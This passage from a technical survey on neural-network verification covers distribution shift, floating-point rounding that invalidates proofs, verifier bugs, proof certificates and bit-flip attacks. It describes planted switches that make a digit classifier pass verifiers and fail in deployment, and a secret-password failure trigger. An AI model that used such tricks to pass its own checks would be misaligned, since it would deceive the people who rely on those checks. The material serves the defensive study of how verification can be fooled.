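The other objection concerns the distribution D, which Jones and colleagues assume is the same for test questions and later questions. They acknowledge that users change their habits and attackers adapt, and they suggest drawing test questions from past usage and updating the forecast while the model is in use. However, questions drawn from past usage won't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

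If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as under D, the failure rate in deployment is at most K times p. With p = 10⁻⁹ and K = 1,000, that is at most one in a million. Wu and Hilton therefore suggest making D wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment, then looking for any chance of catastrophe, however small.

The drawback is that K is enormous. If D consists of random strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular string has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. A model that fails only on one secret 20-token password has a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹⁴ under D, but an attacker who knows the password can make it fail every time. An estimator would have to distinguish 10⁻⁹⁴ from zero to tell that model from a safe one, but the smallest probabilities in Wu and Hilton's tests were around 10⁻⁹.

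## Whether the proof holds for the deployed program

A verifier usually proves a bound for a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed program rounds intermediate results, so its output can differ from the one in the proof. Rounding doesn't affect the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), because it only changes signs and adds zero, which a computer does exactly. The program's worst-case error against x² is therefore also 0.25. But most networks add up hundreds or thousands of products for each activation, and nearly every step can introduce a rounding error.

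### Why the order of addition matters

The usual format for neural networks, 32-bit floating point, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. The exact sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 is 1, but a computer adding them from left to right in this format gets 0, because it has to round 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 after the first addition. If it adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the result is 1. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1.

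A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. The same network can therefore give different outputs on different machines.

Rounding can also break properties that hold for real numbers. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

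### Proofs that failed on deployed networks

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish the theoretical network, a function of real numbers, from the deployed one, which can have several outputs for the same input. They argue that a verifier can be sound for the theoretical network but unsound for the deployed one.

To test whether a proof holds for the deployed program, researchers built hidden switches into a classifier of handwritten digits that made it work normally under some kinds of arithmetic and give wrong labels under others. One version classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another classified 0.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when the same software handled ten at a time.

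They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A configuration passed only if it never declared a manipulated network safe.

| Trigger for the wrong labels | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|
| Different precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

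The verifiers had assumed that the deployed program would use a particular precision and add numbers in a particular order. Szász and his co-authors attributed the four passes on the harder version to luck, because some tools happened to compute wider ranges. The hardest version never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried, so the failure on that version concerns a possible order of addition that they did not observe. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already found inputs that refute the guarantees of two verifiers.

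Someone had to plant these switches, so the results don't show how often rounding breaks a proof about an ordinary network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both cases. The certificates came from a formally verified program that computes in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search refuted none of the test images' certificates at the usual perturbation sizes. It did find failures at sizes of about two millionths or less, but perturbations that small hardly matter in practice.

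Murray then changed the weights of the digit classifier in a way that cancels almost completely in exact arithmetic but greatly enlarges the rounding errors. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search now refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. For a similarly altered photo classifier, the search refuted 7.9% of the certificates. The true shares may be higher, because the search can miss failures. Rounding therefore seems a minor risk for networks that developers trained themselves, but a serious one for weights from an untrusted source.

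### Verifying the program as software

Another approach is to verify the program's code, including its rounding, with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and his co-authors tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The requirement holds in 450 of the programs and fails in the other 462.

To know the true worst-case error in advance, they sometimes tried every input. Sixteen of their networks approximate a polynomial of one variable between −2 and 3. They ran each of these networks on every 32-bit number in that interval, about 2.15 billion inputs, and recorded the input with the largest error. That error is the true worst case for that program on that machine, rounding included. A network with two input variables over the same interval would have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ input combinations, and trying them all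 would take nearly 150 years at a billion runs a second.

They used the results to write requirements for a short interval around each worst input. They set six tolerances for each network, each twice the one before. The first three were too strict for the network to meet, and the last three were wide enough. The table shows the tools' results on all 912 programs, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time per program.

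| Tool | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

Most of the wrong answers were false alarms. PeSCo's ten wrong answers were the only ones that declared a faulty program safe. But the tools could rarely handle whole networks. In every group of programs that included a whole network, they solved fewer than 10% of the tasks on average.

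The benchmark has at least helped developers find bugs. Manino and colleagues ran older versions of ESBMC on it and found that wrong answers dropped from 295 to zero after they published a first version of the benchmark. Progress since then has been uneven, and the 2026 version solved only 114 tasks.

### Allowing for rounding in the proof

Many verifiers protect their own calculations by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the range always contains the exact result. For the three numbers above, adding from left to right gives a range of 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers. But if the verifier adds the two large numbers first, the range contains only 1, and the deployed program may return 0. Outward rounding therefore accounts for the deployed program's rounding only if the verifier uses the same precision and a suitable order of addition. Szász and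 colleagues suspect that finding such an order is NP-hard in general.

Developers can instead make the program always add numbers in the same order. According to *TAO* (2025), this takes considerable engineering and slows the program down. Its method lets results vary within error limits for each operation, but some of those limits are percentiles of measured errors, so they aren't worst-case bounds.

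Standard rounding analysis gives a bound that holds for every order. If a program adds up n products wᵢaᵢ without overflow, then, apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero,

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₙ · Σ|wᵢaᵢ|, where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻¹¹ for 16-bit ones.

Suppose an output is the sum of 4,096 activations between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. The absolute values of the products add up to at most 204.8, and γₙ is about 0.000244, so rounding can change the output by at most 0.05. If the tolerance is 0.2, the verifier has to prove an error of at most 0.15 for the real-number network, leaving 0.05 for rounding. Rounding errors in earlier layers also need a margin, and they can grow on their way to the output. With 16-bit numbers, γₙ is about 6.4 and the margin is about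 1,300, six times the largest possible output, so the bound is useless.

Murray applies the same idea to classifiers. Let M be the computed lead of the chosen class over a rival at a test image, L a limit on how fast the exact lead can change, and δ the size of the permitted perturbation. The label is safe if, for every rival,

M − L·δ − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the test image and E₂ bounds it at every permitted image. The check subtracts rounding twice because the proof goes from the program to real numbers at the first image, and back to the program at the second.

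The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray could certify for 32-bit programs. For the last column, Murray also ran each network with 64-bit numbers and used the measurements to tighten the two margins while keeping the guarantee sound.

| Data | Rounding ignored | With rounding margins | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing images | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
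| Particle physics | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Small photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Rounding affects the photographs most because their pixel values are large compared with the permitted perturbation. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, while the lead that the check requires without rounding depends on the perturbation. With 16-bit numbers, Murray could certify nothing. The checks take a few milliseconds per input. A computer has checked the proofs behind the method, but not the Python program that carries it out.

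Worst-case margins allow for all the rounding errors adding up in the same direction. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that each rounding error averages zero, whatever the earlier errors were. This changes the factor γₙ from roughly n·u to roughly λ·√n·u, where a larger λ gives more confidence in the bound. For the sum of 4,096 products, 99.9% confidence requires λ = 5.6, and the margin falls from 0.05 to about 0.0044.

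In the experiments, the probabilistic bounds were much closer to the measured errors than the worst-case bound was. But the experiments used λ = 1, which makes the formula for the guaranteed probability negative, so the plotted curves describe typical errors and don't guarantee anything. The assumption behind the probabilistic bounds holds by design on hardware that rounds up or down at random in the right proportions. On ordinary hardware it may fail, especially if someone has chosen the weights to make the errors add up.

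With whole-number arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't matter. A sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit whole numbers is at most about 67 million in size, which fits easily into a 32-bit whole number, so the computer adds without rounding. A verifier such as QEBVerif can then include the few remaining rounding steps in its proof. However, the network is coarser and, as the earlier results for 8-bit and 4-bit networks showed, the proof is harder. This also requires a program that calculates with whole numbers, and some compressed networks only store their weights that way and convert them back to floating point before use.

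### Faults in the verifier

A proof can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of image transformers. Zhou and colleagues write that these proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample, so no one could have detected the mistake from the competition results alone.

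SoundnessBench, the set of networks with planted counterexamples described earlier, is designed for such cases. Each of its 26 networks also has regions without a planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every region is unsafe. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A verifier that passes may still have bugs that appear only on other kinds of network.

Many of the wrong answers in the 2025 competition came from tools such as SobolBox that sampled instead of proving. Tools that compute real bounds also make mistakes. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, but these counts don't separate false proofs from other errors.

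### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, so proving them correct is rarely feasible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* recommends having the verifier output its proof as a certificate that a much simpler program can check, so that users only need to trust the checker.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such certificates for Marabou. A certificate contains the tree of cases that the verifier split the problem into and, for each final case, a list of multipliers that expose a contradiction. Suppose the claim is that the output y of the running example stays below 1.1 for x between −1 and 1. In the case x ≥ 0, a counterexample would need

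y = x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.1.

Multiplying each condition by 1 and combining them gives 1.1 ≤ 1, which is impossible. The other case works the same way. By the Farkas lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions like these has no solution. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. If the verifier made a numerical error, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

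The first checker for Marabou was a C++ program, and its users had to trust its code and floating-point calculations. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). They proved properties of the checker and the mathematics it relies on, including the Farkas lemma.

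The competition doesn't require certificates yet, although its organisers name requiring them as a long-term goal. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that probabilistic guarantees still lack certificates, because checking them would require formal libraries for probability theory. Even with a certificate, if the proof concerns a network over real numbers, the deployed program still needs a margin for rounding error.

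### Flipped bits in memory

Every proof about a network assumes that the weights in the computer's memory are the ones the verifier analysed. Attackers can sometimes change them by accessing nearby rows of a memory chip so often that a stored bit flips. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight of 85 changes it to −43. In 32-bit floating point, a single flipped bit can turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present BFAVerifier, a verifier for this threat, in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. It replaces a vulnerable weight with ranges that cover every value the permitted flips could produce, then bounds the output as usual. If that bound is too loose, it uses a mixed-integer solver. They tested it on digit classifiers and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4- to 8-bit weights, and it proved most of the unmanipulated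 networks safe. By default, the guarantee covers only attacks that change a single weight or bias.

### What to ask about a claimed bound

The claim "verified to within 0.3" omits most of what a reader needs to judge it. The table lists the details to ask for and gives them for the running example.

| Item | Questions | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Input domain | Which inputs does the bound cover? What happens to inputs outside it? | Every 32-bit number from −1 to 1 |
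| Reference | What counts as the right answer, and how wrong can it be? | x², exact |
| Norm | How do the errors of several outputs become one number? | One output, absolute difference |
| Tolerance | What harm is it meant to prevent? How much of it is set aside for rounding? | 0.3, with nothing set aside |
| Arithmetic | Does the proof cover real numbers or the program? Which precision and order of addition? | 32-bit program, every step exact |
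| Tool | Which verifier and version? Has a separate program checked the proof? | Algebra by hand, in two cases |
| Undecided cases | Which parts of the domain did the tool fail to settle? | None |

Without an answer in the last row, the other answers may not be enough to establish a worst-case bound. For example, if a tool proves the bound on 95% of the domain and runs out of time on the rest, the worst-case error over the whole domain is still unknown.
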